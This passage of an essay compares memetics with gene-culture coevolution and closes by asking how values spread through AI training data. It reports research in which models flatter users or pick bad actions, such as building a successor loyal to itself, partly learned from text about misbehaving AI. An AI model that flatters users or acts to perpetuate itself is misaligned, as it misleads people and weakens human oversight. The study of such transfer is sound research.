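Some memeticists add that early geneticists didn't know that genes were made of DNA. Kronfeldner answers that geneticists can now identify a gene in the DNA, identify the trait separately, and check one against the other. Memeticists can't expect to do the same, since they admit that an idea has no standard form in the brain. But Mendel couldn't make this check either, and he did well without it because he had found regular ratios in how traits were inherited. Kronfeldner also quotes a more telling historical warning that some early geneticists assumed all kinds of human attributes,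 especially supposedly racial ones, were genetic before they had established a pattern of inheritance, and then searched family trees in vain for the evidence.

A different reply is that genes are hard to delimit too. Bloch had asked whether the meme is the whole tune or only part of it, and Gil-White thinks Bloch gave up too quickly. A stretch of DNA that codes for one protein has a definite start and end, but Williams defined a gene more broadly, as any hereditary information on which selection acts several times faster than the information changes by itself. How long such a gene can be depends partly on how often reproduction breaks up the DNA. Biologists can measure how often two stretches of DNA stay together, so the lack of exact boundaries causes little trouble.

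Dawkins similarly suggested treating two parts of a theory as one meme if nearly everybody who believes one also believes the other. We could try this on the Fifth by asking people who know the first four notes to hum what comes next. If nearly all of them can continue, the longer melody is a reasonable unit, but if most stop, the four notes are. The comparison with genes is a good defence for any tune for which someone has collected these figures.

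The last reply is that a unit only has to be convenient. Turchin, who studies cultural evolution, sees no need to wait for neuroscience, and allows that cultural traits may vary continuously instead of coming in separate pieces. Gil-White's example is a tennis serve. Bob has the best serve at the club and everybody tries to copy it. We can film the players' serves and see whether the average moves towards Bob's, without knowing what is going on in their heads. If it does, and if players who never saw Bob don't change in the same way, then "the serve" is a good unit.

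But the stronger claims of memetics need more than a convenient unit. In 2002 Aunger compared the meme to "a puppeteer pulling invisible strings", a packet of information that manipulates its carriers for its own ends. A unit that researchers define for their own convenience, like a postcode district, can't manipulate anyone. To show that memes spread for their own benefit, memeticists would need units whose boundaries depend on what people actually pass on to one another, and would have to find those boundaries by measurement.

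## Are ideas copied, or rebuilt by each person?

Even if memeticists had agreed on a unit, they would still have had to show that people copy it. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that people mostly rebuild ideas instead. Communication "is not a xerox machine", he said in *An Epidemiology of Representations*. A listener hears a few words and works out what the speaker meant, partly from what the listener already knows and expects.

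Memeticists hold that a meme spreads because of its own features, so those features have to pass from one person to the next. If each person instead rebuilds an idea from their own resources, human minds may explain the form of a widespread idea better than any competition between ideas does.

### Likeness without copying

Sperber argued in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that a cultural item can closely resemble an earlier one, and be linked to it by a chain of causes, without being a copy of it. Aunger's *Conclusion* to the Cambridge volume reports Sperber's three conditions for replication, which match the first three of Aunger's own conditions for a copy. Sperber's objection rests on his third condition, which he calls inheritance and which requires that the likeness come from the source.

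Contagious laughter does not count as copying. One person's laugh sets off another's, and the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh. The first laugh triggered the second but supplied very little of its form.

Suppose people sit in a row, and each draws from memory what the previous person drew. If the first drawing is a meaningless scribble, people will try to copy it line by line, but it will soon change beyond recognition. A five-pointed star will probably reach the end of the row intact, because each person recognises it and draws a star of their own, ignoring any wobbles in the one they saw.

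Each person in the row sees only a drawing and infers the instruction "draw a five-pointed star" from it, which they can do because they already know about stars. This counts against a memeticist who could reply that the instruction itself passes faithfully along the row. Sperber similarly points out that children learning to speak hear only sentences from the people around them and have to work out the grammar for themselves.

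These cases weaken what looked like good evidence for memes, which is that some stories and customs stay recognisable for centuries. Sperber thought the stability of a tradition needs explaining and that faithful copying is only one possible explanation, whereas memeticists could infer faithful copying from the stability itself.

Some things do meet all three of Sperber's conditions. Aunger's examples are photocopies, faxes, chain letters and downloaded web pages. A photocopier reproduces a page whether or not anybody understands it. But this is copying between artefacts, and memetics was supposed to explain copying between minds. Aunger found no model in the memetics literature that put replication in the brain and met Sperber's conditions.

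### How much do people change what they pass on?

Sperber also thought that people change ideas too much for selection to work on them. In a passage that Gil-White quotes, he puts a typical mutation rate for genes at one per million replications. At that rate, even a tiny advantage can build up over many generations. But people hardly ever retell a story exactly, so the mutation rate for stories is close to 100%. If most retellings of a successful story are different stories, the original's success has no lasting effect.

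The anthropologist Scott Atran reached a similar conclusion in *The Trouble with Memes* (2001), where he called high-fidelity transmission of culture the exception, not the rule. Part of his evidence was that when people explained sayings such as "Let a thousand flowers bloom", their interpretations varied widely and often kept little of the original. This is good evidence that meanings don't pass intact from person to person, but weaker evidence against copying in general, since the same people could presumably have repeated the words perfectly. Whether a saying is copied faithfully depends on whether the meme is its wording or its meaning, and the meaning is probably what matters for its effect on behaviour.

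Sperber and Atran thought that people change ideas in consistent ways, not at random. Cultural attraction is the tendency of people to rebuild what they learn towards certain forms, whichever version they encountered. These forms, such as the five-pointed star, are called attractors. *When does psychology drive culture?* (Morin, 2011) gives a main hypothesis of this school, that ideas and practices owe most of their success and stability to mechanisms that all human minds share. Jansson describes the theory as one of biased transformation rather than selection.

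The best evidence for attraction comes from transmission chains, which are laboratory versions of the row of people drawing stars. For example, one participant hears a story and retells it after a short delay, the next hears only that retelling, and so on. Nettle (2020) reviews these experiments in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*. Within a few steps the result often bears little relation to the original, and the changes run in consistent directions. Regular grammar and rhythms common in the world's music emerge this way, though the experimenters did not obviously plant them.

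Selection can't explain these results, because every participant has exactly one successor, so no version can leave more copies than another. Nettle thinks they suggest that transformation plays a very large role in real culture. That seems plausible, but the design prevents participants from choosing between versions or comparing several sources, as people often do outside the laboratory. The experiments therefore show what transformation can do alone, but not how much it matters when selection also operates.

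### Selection and transmission in one equation

The two forces can be compared with an equation that George Price published in 1970. It applies to any population in which we know each member's trait and who learned from whom:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*) / w̄

- *z* is a number for one person's trait, such as how repetitive their songs are. z̄ is its average across the population, and Δz̄ is how much that average changes in one round of learning.
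- *w* is the number of copies a person leaves, counting each learner as one copy, and w̄ is its average. (In the "Auld Lang Syne" example, *w* was a ratio between two versions.)
- Δ*z*, with no bar, is the average difference between a person's trait and the traits of those who learned from them.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*, the average of *w* times *z* minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive if people with a higher *z* tend to leave more copies.
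- E means the average across the population. Here it is the average of *w* times Δ*z*, so a change counts for more if it happens to the learners of a popular source.

The derivation of the equation starts with a person with trait *z* who has *w* learners, whose average trait is *z* + Δ*z*. The average among all learners is therefore E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) / w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, and separating out the part that contains Δ*z* gives the two terms above.

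The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures transmission, meaning any consistent change that people make to what they learn. In genetics the transmission term is usually about zero, because cells copy DNA very accurately and mutations aren't biased towards useful changes. Biologists who see a trait change steadily in one direction can therefore usually infer selection, but researchers who study culture can't, because human memory and habits of thought also change ideas in particular directions.

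In an invented example, half of a population of 100 knows version 1 of a story (*z* = 1) and half knows version 0 (*z* = 0). Version 1 is more popular, so each person who knows it has 1.2 learners on average, compared with 0.8 for version 0. The average across the population, w̄, is 1. The 50 people who know version 1 have 60 learners in total, so if everybody copied perfectly, version 1 would rise from 50% to 60%, and this increase of 0.10 is the selection term.

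Suppose 30% of those who hear version 1 rebuild it as version 0, perhaps because version 0 has a more familiar ending, and nobody does the reverse. Of the 60 learners who hear version 1, 18 end up with version 0. The transmission term is −0.18, and version 1 falls to 42% although more people learned from those who told it. The table shows other rates, and its last column gives the share that version 1 approaches if the process continues for many rounds with the same numbers.

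| Share of version 1 rebuilt as version 0 | Selection | Transmission | Version 1 after one round | Version 1 in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | +0.10 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.06 | 54% | 70% |
| one in six | +0.10 | −0.10 | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | +0.10 | −0.18 | 42% | 10% |

If the population starts evenly divided, the two forces balance when people rebuild version 1 one time in six. If they rebuild it more than a third of the time, it eventually disappears. At lower rates both versions survive, but version 1 may still be rare even though people favour it. At 30%, it ends up in only a tenth of the population, and somebody who counted versions after many rounds might conclude that people disliked it.

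Nettle makes the same point with a simulation of 1,000 singers over twenty generations, in which each singer learns from five others. In the first version, singers with simpler songs attract more learners. In the second, learners choose singers at random but replace details they forget with more predictable ones. In the third, elaborate songs carry prestige and attract more learners, but those learners forget so much that songs get simpler anyway. The graphs of average complexity look almost identical for all three versions, even though selection favours simplicity in the first, is absent in the second and favours complexity in the third.

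Researchers have to measure the terms separately to tell such cases apart. Nettle cites an experiment on why disgusting stories spread, in which Eriksson and Coultas recorded which stories participants chose to read and, separately, how participants changed a story when they retold it. Both choices and retellings favoured disgusting content, which researchers could not have learned by counting stories on the internet.

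Nettle accepts that the Price equation has limits. It is true by definition, so it describes a change that has already happened and doesn't predict the next one. It also requires influence to run one way, from source to learner. If two colleagues send a draft theory back and forth until both believe something new, neither is the ancestor, and we can't count the copies that either has left. The equation is better suited to training a student model on a fixed teacher's text, since the student doesn't change the teacher. Nettle also borrows a remark from Godfrey-Smith that if there are too many parents, there are none. Pre-training on the web has this problem because the text has millions of sources, so the equation suits it much less well.

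### Can poor copying still add up?

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) defended gene-culture coevolution against Sperber and Atran. They accepted as plausible that, for much of culture, people infer ideas instead of copying them, the inferences are often inaccurate, and many ideas don't come in separate units. But they denied that this rules out cumulative evolution by selection, and built three mathematical models to show why.

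One of the models has only two ideas, A and B. A learner observes several people, may misread each of them, and adopts whichever idea seems more common. Suppose everybody holds A and each person has a 20% chance of being misread. A learner who observes only one person adopts B 20% of the time, but a learner who observes ten people adopts it only about 2% of the time. The population can therefore keep an idea that its members are bad at copying. If people with A are also twice as successful as people with B, and learners prefer to copy successful people, A readily spreads.

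This model answers Sperber's point about mutation rates, but it is a weaker answer to his point about attraction, because Henrich and Boyd made both kinds of misreading equally likely. If learners in the same calculation instead misread A as B one time in five but never the reverse, and half the population starts with A, A's share falls to about 27% after one round and below 3% after two. A survives only if more than about 78% of people start with it. Following the majority protects common ideas from errors, but it can speed up the loss of an idea that people tend to misread.

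Their model of skills does allow for errors in a consistent direction. Everybody tries to copy the most skilled person, for example the best arrow maker, and most do worse. The typical shortfall is *α*, and *β* measures how widely the results scatter. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each round by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Scatter helps, because a few learners do better than their model through luck or a useful mistake, and everybody copies the best of them in the next round. A larger group has more of these lucky learners. If *α* is 5 and *β* is 1, skill improves only in groups of more than about 83. A group of 50 loses about half a point per round, and a group of 200 gains about 0.9. Henrich has used this result to explain how the people of Tasmania lost technologies over the last 8,000 years, after a sudden fall in population.

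In the skills model, skill accumulates even though no two people ever have exactly the same version of it. This contradicts the claim that cumulative evolution needs faithful copies. But the model assumes that learners can tell who is best, which is reasonable for making arrows and much less so for beliefs about the afterlife. Henrich and Boyd expect no steady improvement where people's errors are large and similar, and they suggest some religious beliefs as an example.

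The remaining model deals with attractors directly. In it, people can think of the Moon as a conscious being, a lump of rock, or something in between, such as a rock whose colour shows its mood. The mixtures are hard to keep in mind, so a learner who meets one infers something closer to one of the two simple views. Henrich and Boyd also made learners slightly more likely to learn from people nearer the rock view. In a simulation with 200 people, nearly everybody soon held one of the simple views, and from then on the slight preference determined which view won. The mathematics is then approximately the same as for two discrete replicators, and the approximation improves as the attractors get stronger.

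So strong attractors don't always make selection irrelevant, although Sperber had suggested they do. But this result requires at least two attractors, and learners must usually end up at the same one as the person they learned from. With a single attractor, everybody moves to it, and no variation is left for selection to act on. If learners often switch attractors, the switching can outweigh selection, as it did in the example of the story, where listeners rebuilt version 1 as version 0 30% of the time. Experiments would have to measure how often people switch, and the rate probably differs between, say, share-cropping contracts and ghost stories.

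The models show that cultural evolution can work without accurate copying. Boyd and Richerson had never assumed it needed accurate copying, and half of the 38 models in their 1985 book allow continuous traits and any amount of error. But the models don't support the idea of memes. Henrich and Boyd conclude that adaptive cultural evolution doesn't require discrete units, contrary to what Dawkins claimed. Gil-White, who also defends Darwinian accounts of culture, calls replication "a red herring". Even in the Moon example, where the population behaves as if it contained two replicators, the two views stay distinct because of how people think, so calling them memes would add nothing to the explanation.

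### When two things are alike

Aunger lists several ways people can come to hold similar beliefs without passing them to each other. They may be born with a disposition towards the belief, learn it separately from similar surroundings, or pick it up from tools and buildings that earlier generations left behind. Boyd and Richerson have good arguments that genes and individual learning can't explain most of culture. Human knowledge grows too fast to be genetic, and groups in the same environment often have different customs. But these arguments are about culture as a whole, so a particular belief or habit may still be an exception.

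Sperber's objection adds a harder case, in which one person influences another and the two end up alike, but the likeness comes mostly from the learner. Similarity between a source and a recipient is therefore not enough to show copying, even if we know they were in contact. The clumsy arrow makers also show that one person can influence another without the two ending up alike.

The same problem arises when a student model flatters users as much as its teacher does. Pre-training may have left the student so inclined to flatter that almost any friendly dialogue would bring it out, in which case flattery is an attractor and the teacher's text only triggers it. This ambiguity recurs at every round of experiments that retrain models on model output, and resolving it takes controls that vary the source of the text. If students trained on a blunt teacher's text flatter users just as much, their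 flattery didn't come from the teacher.

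## Why did memetics predict so little when a rival theory produced tests?

Memeticists also had to explain why some memes spread and others don't. Their favourite example was religion. In his 1976 chapter, Dawkins argued that the idea of hell fire perpetuates itself because it deeply frightens people, and that it became linked with the idea of God because each helped the other survive. He doubted that priests were clever enough to have planned this. Blackmore, in *Darwin and Humanity*, adds that religions promise eternal life only to people who obey the rules, which include passing the religion on.

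### Fitness inferred from success

Memeticists borrowed the word "fitness" from biology for a meme's tendency to leave copies. Suppose the share of a population that believes in hell rises from 20% to 30% in one generation. By the formula for "Auld Lang Syne", the belief's relative success, *w*, is about 1.7. If the share falls to 10% instead, *w* is about 0.4. Every possible result fits some value of *w*, so if we know a belief's fitness only from its spread, we can't use its fitness to explain the spread.

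The verbal version is just as flexible. In much of western Europe, only a minority of people now believe in hell, although the doctrine is as frightening as ever. A memeticist could say that rival memes have outcompeted it, and that may be true. But if belief in hell had grown, the same memeticist could have explained the growth by how frightening the doctrine is.

The biologist Jerry Coyne made this objection in a 1999 review of Blackmore's *The Meme Machine* and repeated it in *An evolutionary psychology book that shows the discipline's value* (2020), a post on his website Why Evolution Is True. He compares memetic explanations to saying that aspirin relieves pain because of its pain-relieving properties. He thinks memetics offers no way to find out why Christianity took hold in the late Roman Empire. The objection doesn't apply to genes because biologists can learn what a gene does before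 they see whether it spreads. For example, they can put dark and pale moths on tree trunks, count how many of each the birds eat, and predict which colour will become more common.

Kronfeldner turned the objection into a dilemma. If memeticists explain a meme's success by people's interests and psychology, they are giving the traditional explanation in new words. If they don't, they are only saying that surviving memes are good at surviving. Tyler quotes this in *Memetics Criticisms* and tries to answer it by arguing that genetics doesn't explain why some genes are fitter than others either. Biologists get that explanation from ecology, he says, and we similarly know a good deal about which ideas spread, such as which messages people repeat on social networks.

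Tyler is right that we can sometimes know a meme's fitness in advance. His reply also partly answers Coyne's complaint that calling apple pie with ice cream a meme adds nothing to the explanation that it is popular because it tastes good. A biologist who explains a moth's survival by the eyesight of birds is still describing natural selection, so a memeticist may appeal to taste. But the biologist can combine facts about eyesight with a theory of inheritance to predict how the moth population will change. The memeticist needs a comparable prediction about apple pie that we couldn't get from a taste test alone.

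*A meme at Eton* (Prospect, 1999) was a fairly friendly review of Susan Blackmore's *The Meme Machine*, but it called the book's way of thinking "too easy". Blackmore suggests that kindness spreads because people spend more time with kind people and so have more chances to copy them. The reviewer replied that kindness also has drawbacks, so people won't just get nicer and nicer. Without an estimate of how strong either effect is, the theory fits a population that becomes kinder, becomes crueller or stays the same.

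Blackmore, in *Do memes make sense?*, says that memetic theories of altruism lead to testable predictions about who imitates which behaviours from whom. This seems right, since a study could test whether people copy a generous stranger's taste in hats more often than a mean stranger's. But a psychologist who had never heard of memes would probably make the same prediction, because people tend to imitate those they like.

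### Measuring fitness before the spread

To avoid circular explanations, memetics has to measure fitness separately from spread. The biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that we gain no insight by calling the opening of Beethoven's Fifth a powerful meme only because it is common. In *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, Ramsey and De Block quote him and try to rescue the concept of cultural fitness. They would count the people who adopt something rather than the copies of it, so a warehouse full of unsold CDs would add nothing to a symphony's fitness.

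Ramsey and De Block then separate two quantities that affect how common something becomes. Transmissibility is the chance that a person exposed to it adopts it, and stickiness is the chance that the person then keeps it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) illustrates stickiness with recipes. Home cooks try many dishes but make most only once or twice.

We could measure both quantities for the idea of hell. Researchers could write two versions of a sermon for an invented religion, identical except that one threatens unbelievers with hell, and randomly assign people to hear one of them. They would record how many people accept each version, how many repeat it to a friend, and how many still hold it months later. Then they would use these figures to forecast how each version would spread in a new group whose members can talk to one another. The forecast could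 fail because, for example, people might remember the frightening version better but be too embarrassed to repeat it.

An invented example shows why both measurements matter. In one town, people hear the frightening version once a month. Each time, 40% of non-believers accept it and half of believers drop it. In another town, people hear the mild version once a month, and each time 10% of non-believers accept it and 5% of believers drop it. After one month, 40% of the first town believes and 10% of the second. The mild version overtakes in the seventh month, and in the long run about 67% of its town believes it, compared with 44% for the frightening version. A memeticist who measured only how readily people accept each version would have wrongly predicted that the frightening one would end up with more believers.

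### Edmonds's three challenges

In his 2002 letter to the *Journal of Memetics*, Edmonds set out three results that he thought would let memetics survive. He called himself a "memetic agnostic" and wanted memeticists to start with something mundane that they could prove beyond serious doubt.

He asked first for a conclusive case study. The copying mechanism had to be physical, not hidden in people's minds, and it had to make few errors while still allowing some variation. The lines of descent had to be long and unbroken so that adaptations had time to build up. If thousands of people take an idea from the same book but hardly anybody passes it on, the idea is popular but can't evolve. Over a long period, the more successful variants had to have identifiable advantages in getting copied, not just a plausible story about why they did well. Finally, the numbers had to fit population genetics,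 including the Price equation.

Edmonds suggested looking at nursery rhymes and legal phrases. Children learn nursery rhymes by heart, rhyme and metre help them avoid mistakes, and cheap printed books preserve versions from hundreds of years ago. Lawyers copy word for word the phrases that have succeeded in court, because a new wording might be interpreted differently.

His next challenge was to produce a theory that predicts when a memetic model is more useful than an ordinary one. Suppose somebody tells a friend that the 192 bus from Stockport goes to central Manchester. The friend might tell one more person, but people who need to be sure will check the timetable, so the chains stay short. People believe the fact and repeat it because it's true and helps them get to Manchester. If the company changed the route, the belief would soon die out, however catchy it was.

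A nursery rhyme may be different. If almost any monotonous, rhythmic words would get a child to sleep, then the usefulness of rhymes doesn't explain why one is more common than another. The most common rhyme may be the easiest to remember, in which case it makes sense to analyse its success separately from any benefit to parents. Edmonds thought a theory might compare how much a feature of a meme helps the meme spread with how much it helps the person who carries it. The theory would have to use information that researchers can get, which rules out the detailed contents of people's minds, and they would have to check it against observations.

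The remaining challenge was to build a computer simulation in which memetic evolution emerges without being programmed in. The simulated individuals had to behave in ways that outsiders would find believable, and they couldn't be given a rule to imitate one another. Imitation had to arise because it was useful to them, and the copied patterns then had to start evolving largely on their own. This had to happen under some conditions but not others. The task is much harder than the other two, and Edmonds compared it to simulating the origin of life from chemicals. It also seems less necessary, since a good case study of real nursery rhymes would be convincing even if nobody could explain how imitation began.

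He predicted that academics would increasingly ignore memetics if its proponents didn't meet the challenges. By the time the journal closed three years later, he was writing about why memetics had failed to produce substantive results.

### Where researchers did measure copying

Other researchers have come close to meeting the first challenge, mostly by choosing things that are easy to copy and record. Lachlan, Ratmann and Nowicki recorded 615 male swamp sparrows in the north-eastern United States for *Cultural conformity generates extremely stable traditions in bird song* (2018). They compared the mix of songs with simulations of different ways of learning. From this they inferred that young birds copy a syllable wrongly less than 2% of the time and favour the syllables they hear most. At that rate, some song traditions could last more than 500 years. The researchers didn't watch each bird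 learn, so the error rate depends on the simulations being roughly right.

Chain letters leave better evidence of descent. For *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories* (2003), Bennett, Li and Ma collected 33 versions of a letter that promised good luck to people who sent it on and threatened those who didn't. People had retyped and photocopied it for years, and each new error tended to appear in all later copies, so the researchers could reconstruct a family tree with the kind of method biologists use for species. Like the idea of hell as Dawkins describes it, the letter combines a threat with an instruction to pass it on, and here we can be sure that people copied the words. But a family tree shows only descent. To show that the threat helped the letter spread, we'd have to compare it with similar letters that made no threats.

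*Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2016) used a much larger sample, thousands of texts that Facebook users copied and pasted into their own posts. One, from 2009, began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", and more than 470,000 people posted it in exactly the same words. Others altered it, and their friends copied the altered versions. The researchers found that the rate of alteration predicted how copies were distributed among variants, in line with a mathematical model from evolutionary biology. Some phrases also seemed to help a text get copied, and these turned up in otherwise unrelated texts. The study comes close to meeting all of Edmonds's criteria, although the lineages were short and the researchers observed the phrases' advantage without assigning phrases to posts at random.

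It is less clear whether any of this work needed the word "meme". Adamic and colleagues used it, as did the biologists Alejandro Lynch and Allan Baker in their 1990s studies of chaffinch songs. The word may have helped them see that formulas from population genetics would apply. But every measurement stays the same if we replace "meme" with "song type" or "variant", and Boyd, Richerson and others had already borrowed such formulas without it. Copied texts are also unusually easy cases, because a pasted sentence has definite boundaries and a computer copies it perfectly unless somebody edits it. They show that natural selection among copied texts is possible, but they don't help much to explain belief in God.

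### A model of following the majority

Gene-culture coevolution starts from the fact that people inherit both genes and learned habits, and that each can affect which versions of the other spread. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, distinguishes the general study of how individual learning changes societies from "cultural Darwinism", the narrower view that cultural change is a process of selection. Much of gene-culture coevolution falls under the general study. Its theorists propose a rule for how individuals learn, calculate what would happen to a population that followed it, and run experiments to see whether people follow the rule.

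One such rule is conformist transmission, the tendency to adopt a common behaviour even more often than its frequency would suggest. In the simplest model from Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book, each learner observes three people at random. If all three do the same thing, the learner does it too. If two of them do it, the learner adopts it with probability (2 + *D*)/3, and if only one does, with probability (1 − *D*)/3. *D* measures the strength of conformity. When *D* is 0, the learner is in effect copying one of the three at random, and when *D* is 1, the learner always follows the majority. If *p* is the share of people who have the behaviour now, the share in the next round is

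*p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

Suppose that 60% of people eat with chopsticks and *D* is 0.5. A learner meets three chopstick users 21.6% of the time and adopts chopsticks with probability 1, meets two 43.2% of the time and adopts them with probability 0.833, and meets one 28.8% of the time and adopts them with probability 0.167. The share of chopstick users therefore rises to 62.4%, which matches the formula. If only 40% used chopsticks, the share would fall to 37.6%. Conformity makes common behaviours more common and rare ones rarer, whatever the behaviours are.

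If one behaviour is better, we can add *Bp*(1 − *p*) to the model, where *B* is the strength of people's preference for that behaviour. The better behaviour then spreads only if its share is already above (1 − *B*/*D*)/2. With *B* at 0.2 and *D* at 0.5, the threshold is 30%. So a useful invention can die out in a conformist population because too few people start with it, and an outsider who introduces it to half a village at once should have much more success than one who introduces it to a single family.

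*D* also avoids the circularity problem, because experimenters can estimate it without knowing what has spread. They show participants groups with majorities of different sizes and record what each participant chooses. If 60% of a group makes a choice, participants are conformists in this sense only if more than 60% of them copy it, so it is not enough for most of them to join the majority.

Chvaja describes an experiment by McElreath and colleagues in which participants who knew how successful other people had been copied the more successful ones. When the others had done equally well on average, participants copied the more common choice. Efferson and colleagues (2008), in *Conformists and mavericks*, found that most participants followed the majority disproportionately, but a sizeable minority ignored it. So *D* varies from person to person, and a model with one value for everybody is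 at best an approximation. The stakes in such experiments are also small, and we can't assume that people choose a religion in the same way.

The theory has also led to estimates that rule out some explanations. Boyd and Richerson argue that groups with better customs may replace or absorb other groups. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups died out, and concluded that this process would need about 500 to 1,000 years. Chvaja counts this as support for the theory, but it is only a check that the process is fast enough to matter. It does rule out such competition as an explanation for a custom that took over in fifty years.

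### How well have the results held up?

The best-known case of culture changing genes is adults' ability to digest milk. Most people gradually lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after early childhood, but some carry a genetic variant that keeps their bodies making lactase, the enzyme that breaks it down. On the usual account, once people kept cattle, those with the variant got more nourishment from milk and left more children. This account predicts that the variant is most common where people have herded cattle longest, and Chvaja reports that it is.

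The link between dairying and the gene is still well supported, but the simple explanation is now in doubt. In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, Evershed, Davey Smith and colleagues (2022) compared milk fats in thousands of pieces of ancient pottery with DNA from prehistoric people. Europeans had used milk for thousands of years before the variant became common, and changes in milk use didn't explain its spread well. Signs of famine and disease explained it better. The researchers suggest that milk usually causes people without the variant only mild discomfort, but that diarrhoea can kill those who are already starving or ill. If so, dairying would still be necessary for the gene to spread, but the timing would depend on famine and disease.

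Chvaja also cites a study by Chiao and Blizinsky (2010), which fared much worse. They compared 29 countries and found that a short version of a gene that helps transport serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, was more common where people put the group before the individual. They proposed that this version makes people more prone to depression under stress, and that collectivist customs protect them. Eisenberg and Hayes (2011), in *Testing the null hypothesis*, objected that neighbouring countries share ancestors and customs, so 29 countries aren't 29 independent pieces of evidence. Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) tested the most-studied candidate genes for depression, including this one, in samples of up to several hundred thousand people. They found no clear evidence that the gene affects depression, alone or combined with stress, which removes the main reason for expecting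 the correlation.

The evidence on moralizing gods is more mixed. The hypothesis is that belief in gods who punish people for wronging one another helped strangers to cooperate, and so helped societies to grow. Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016) had 591 people in eight communities divide coins between a distant stranger of the same religion and either themselves or a neighbour. People who thought their god knew more and punished more were fairer to the strangers. This fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that belief in such gods came before large societies.

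Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) tried to determine which came first using a database of historical societies, and reported that moralizing gods usually appeared after societies had become large and complex. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) then showed that the result depended on treating missing evidence about such gods as evidence that people didn't believe in them. Evidence was missing most often for early societies, which often had no writing. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper but reached a similar conclusion in a later reanalysis, so the historical question remains open.

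The rival theory has a patchy record and is better described as productive than confirmed. Still, its claims were specific enough for critics to check them and find the mistakes. Blackmore's account of hell used no data, so it could not have been retracted for miscoding.

### Was the difference about who benefits?

Chvaja thinks the main reason for the contrast is that gene-culture theorists usually asked how a custom affects the survival and reproduction of the people who have it. If customs tend to help people, they should vary with local conditions, which researchers can check. *Towards a unified science of cultural evolution* (Mesoudi, Whiten and Laland, 2005) describes a good example. Holden built a family tree of 75 Bantu languages from their basic vocabulary. She and Mace then used the relationships among their speakers to study inheritance, and concluded that groups that acquired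 cattle tended to switch from passing wealth through the mother's line to passing it through the father's.

Memeticists mostly insisted that memes can spread whether or not they help anybody. On Chvaja's account, this led them to expect customs to spread independently of local conditions, which is close to what a researcher would assume if no theory were true. He raises a similar objection to Blackmore's claim that humans evolved large brains because better imitators had more surviving children, since she doesn't specify the circumstances in which this should happen. He traces the memeticists' view to Dawkins, who wanted a replicator with interests separate from those of genes, while Boyd and Richerson began with mathematical models of when learning from others is beneficial.

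The basic idea of a meme did not require this. In 2001 John Gottsch argued in the *Journal of Memetics* itself that religious memes spread because they helped believers to reproduce. Chvaja accepts that his explanation is incomplete. He mentions the popular books published without peer review, and speculates that the individualism of the 1980s and 1990s made memeticists less interested in benefits to groups.

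A comparison of two theories can't show which of their many differences was decisive. Asking who benefits probably helped, but it doesn't guarantee a test. Someone who assumes that every lasting custom is useful can always imagine a use for it, just as a memeticist can always imagine why a meme was catchy. And the sparrow researchers got precise results without showing that any song was good for the birds that sang it. Mesoudi and colleagues have a simpler explanation. They suggest that biology has made more progress than anthropology because biologists have been willing to use crude assumptions and workable methods. The model of conformity is similarly crude, with two behaviours, three people to observe and one number for how strongly learners follow the majority, and an experimenter can measure that number in an afternoon.

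## What is claimed when values are said to spread through training data?

People who say that values spread through training data may mean any of four things. A model may acquire a trait from its training data (transfer). Later models trained on its output may keep the trait (persistence) or show it more strongly (amplification). Some variants may also become common in training data because they have features that get them copied (selection for spreading). People can easily take evidence for one of these as evidence for the others.

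Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model flatters users in 10% of its replies. Developers train model 1 on text from a very flattering teacher, model 2 on the replies of model 1, and so on. The share of flattering replies might then follow any of these paths:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer only | 30% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Transfer and persistence | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
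| Transfer and amplification | 30% | 46% | 63% | 77% |

Selection for spreading has no row of its own because it concerns the cause of a change. The figures in the last row could result from each model exaggerating the flattery it learned. They could also result if every model matched its data exactly, but users posted flattering replies online twice as often as plain ones and developers trained the next model on the posted replies. Selection could also be at work in the middle row. If users still posted flattering replies twice as often, but each model flattered only 65% as often as the text it learned from, the figure would stay at 30%.

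### Transfer

A trait transfers if a model trained on certain data shows more of the trait than an otherwise identical model trained without that data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models learn to behave badly partly from text about AI that behaves badly. They pre-trained models from scratch, varied only the text about AI, and had each model choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to build a successor loyal to itself. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and a model trained on very little text about AI chose it 31% of the time. Another model, trained on the same kind of text as the ordinary one plus millions of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, chose it 9% of the time.

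The models seem to have learned more than the answers to particular questions. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had generated no documents, documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 40% to 6%. Documents about badly behaved AI had a much weaker effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions and not at all on the second. So the experiment is good evidence that text about AI affects a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that adding more bad examples makes a model broadly worse.

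Some developers rely on transfer deliberately. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes at length the values and character that the company wants its Claude models to have. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company claims that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude also uses it to write conversations and rank possible replies, and these can become training data for future versions. The company warns readers to keep in mind the gap between its intentions and what the models do.

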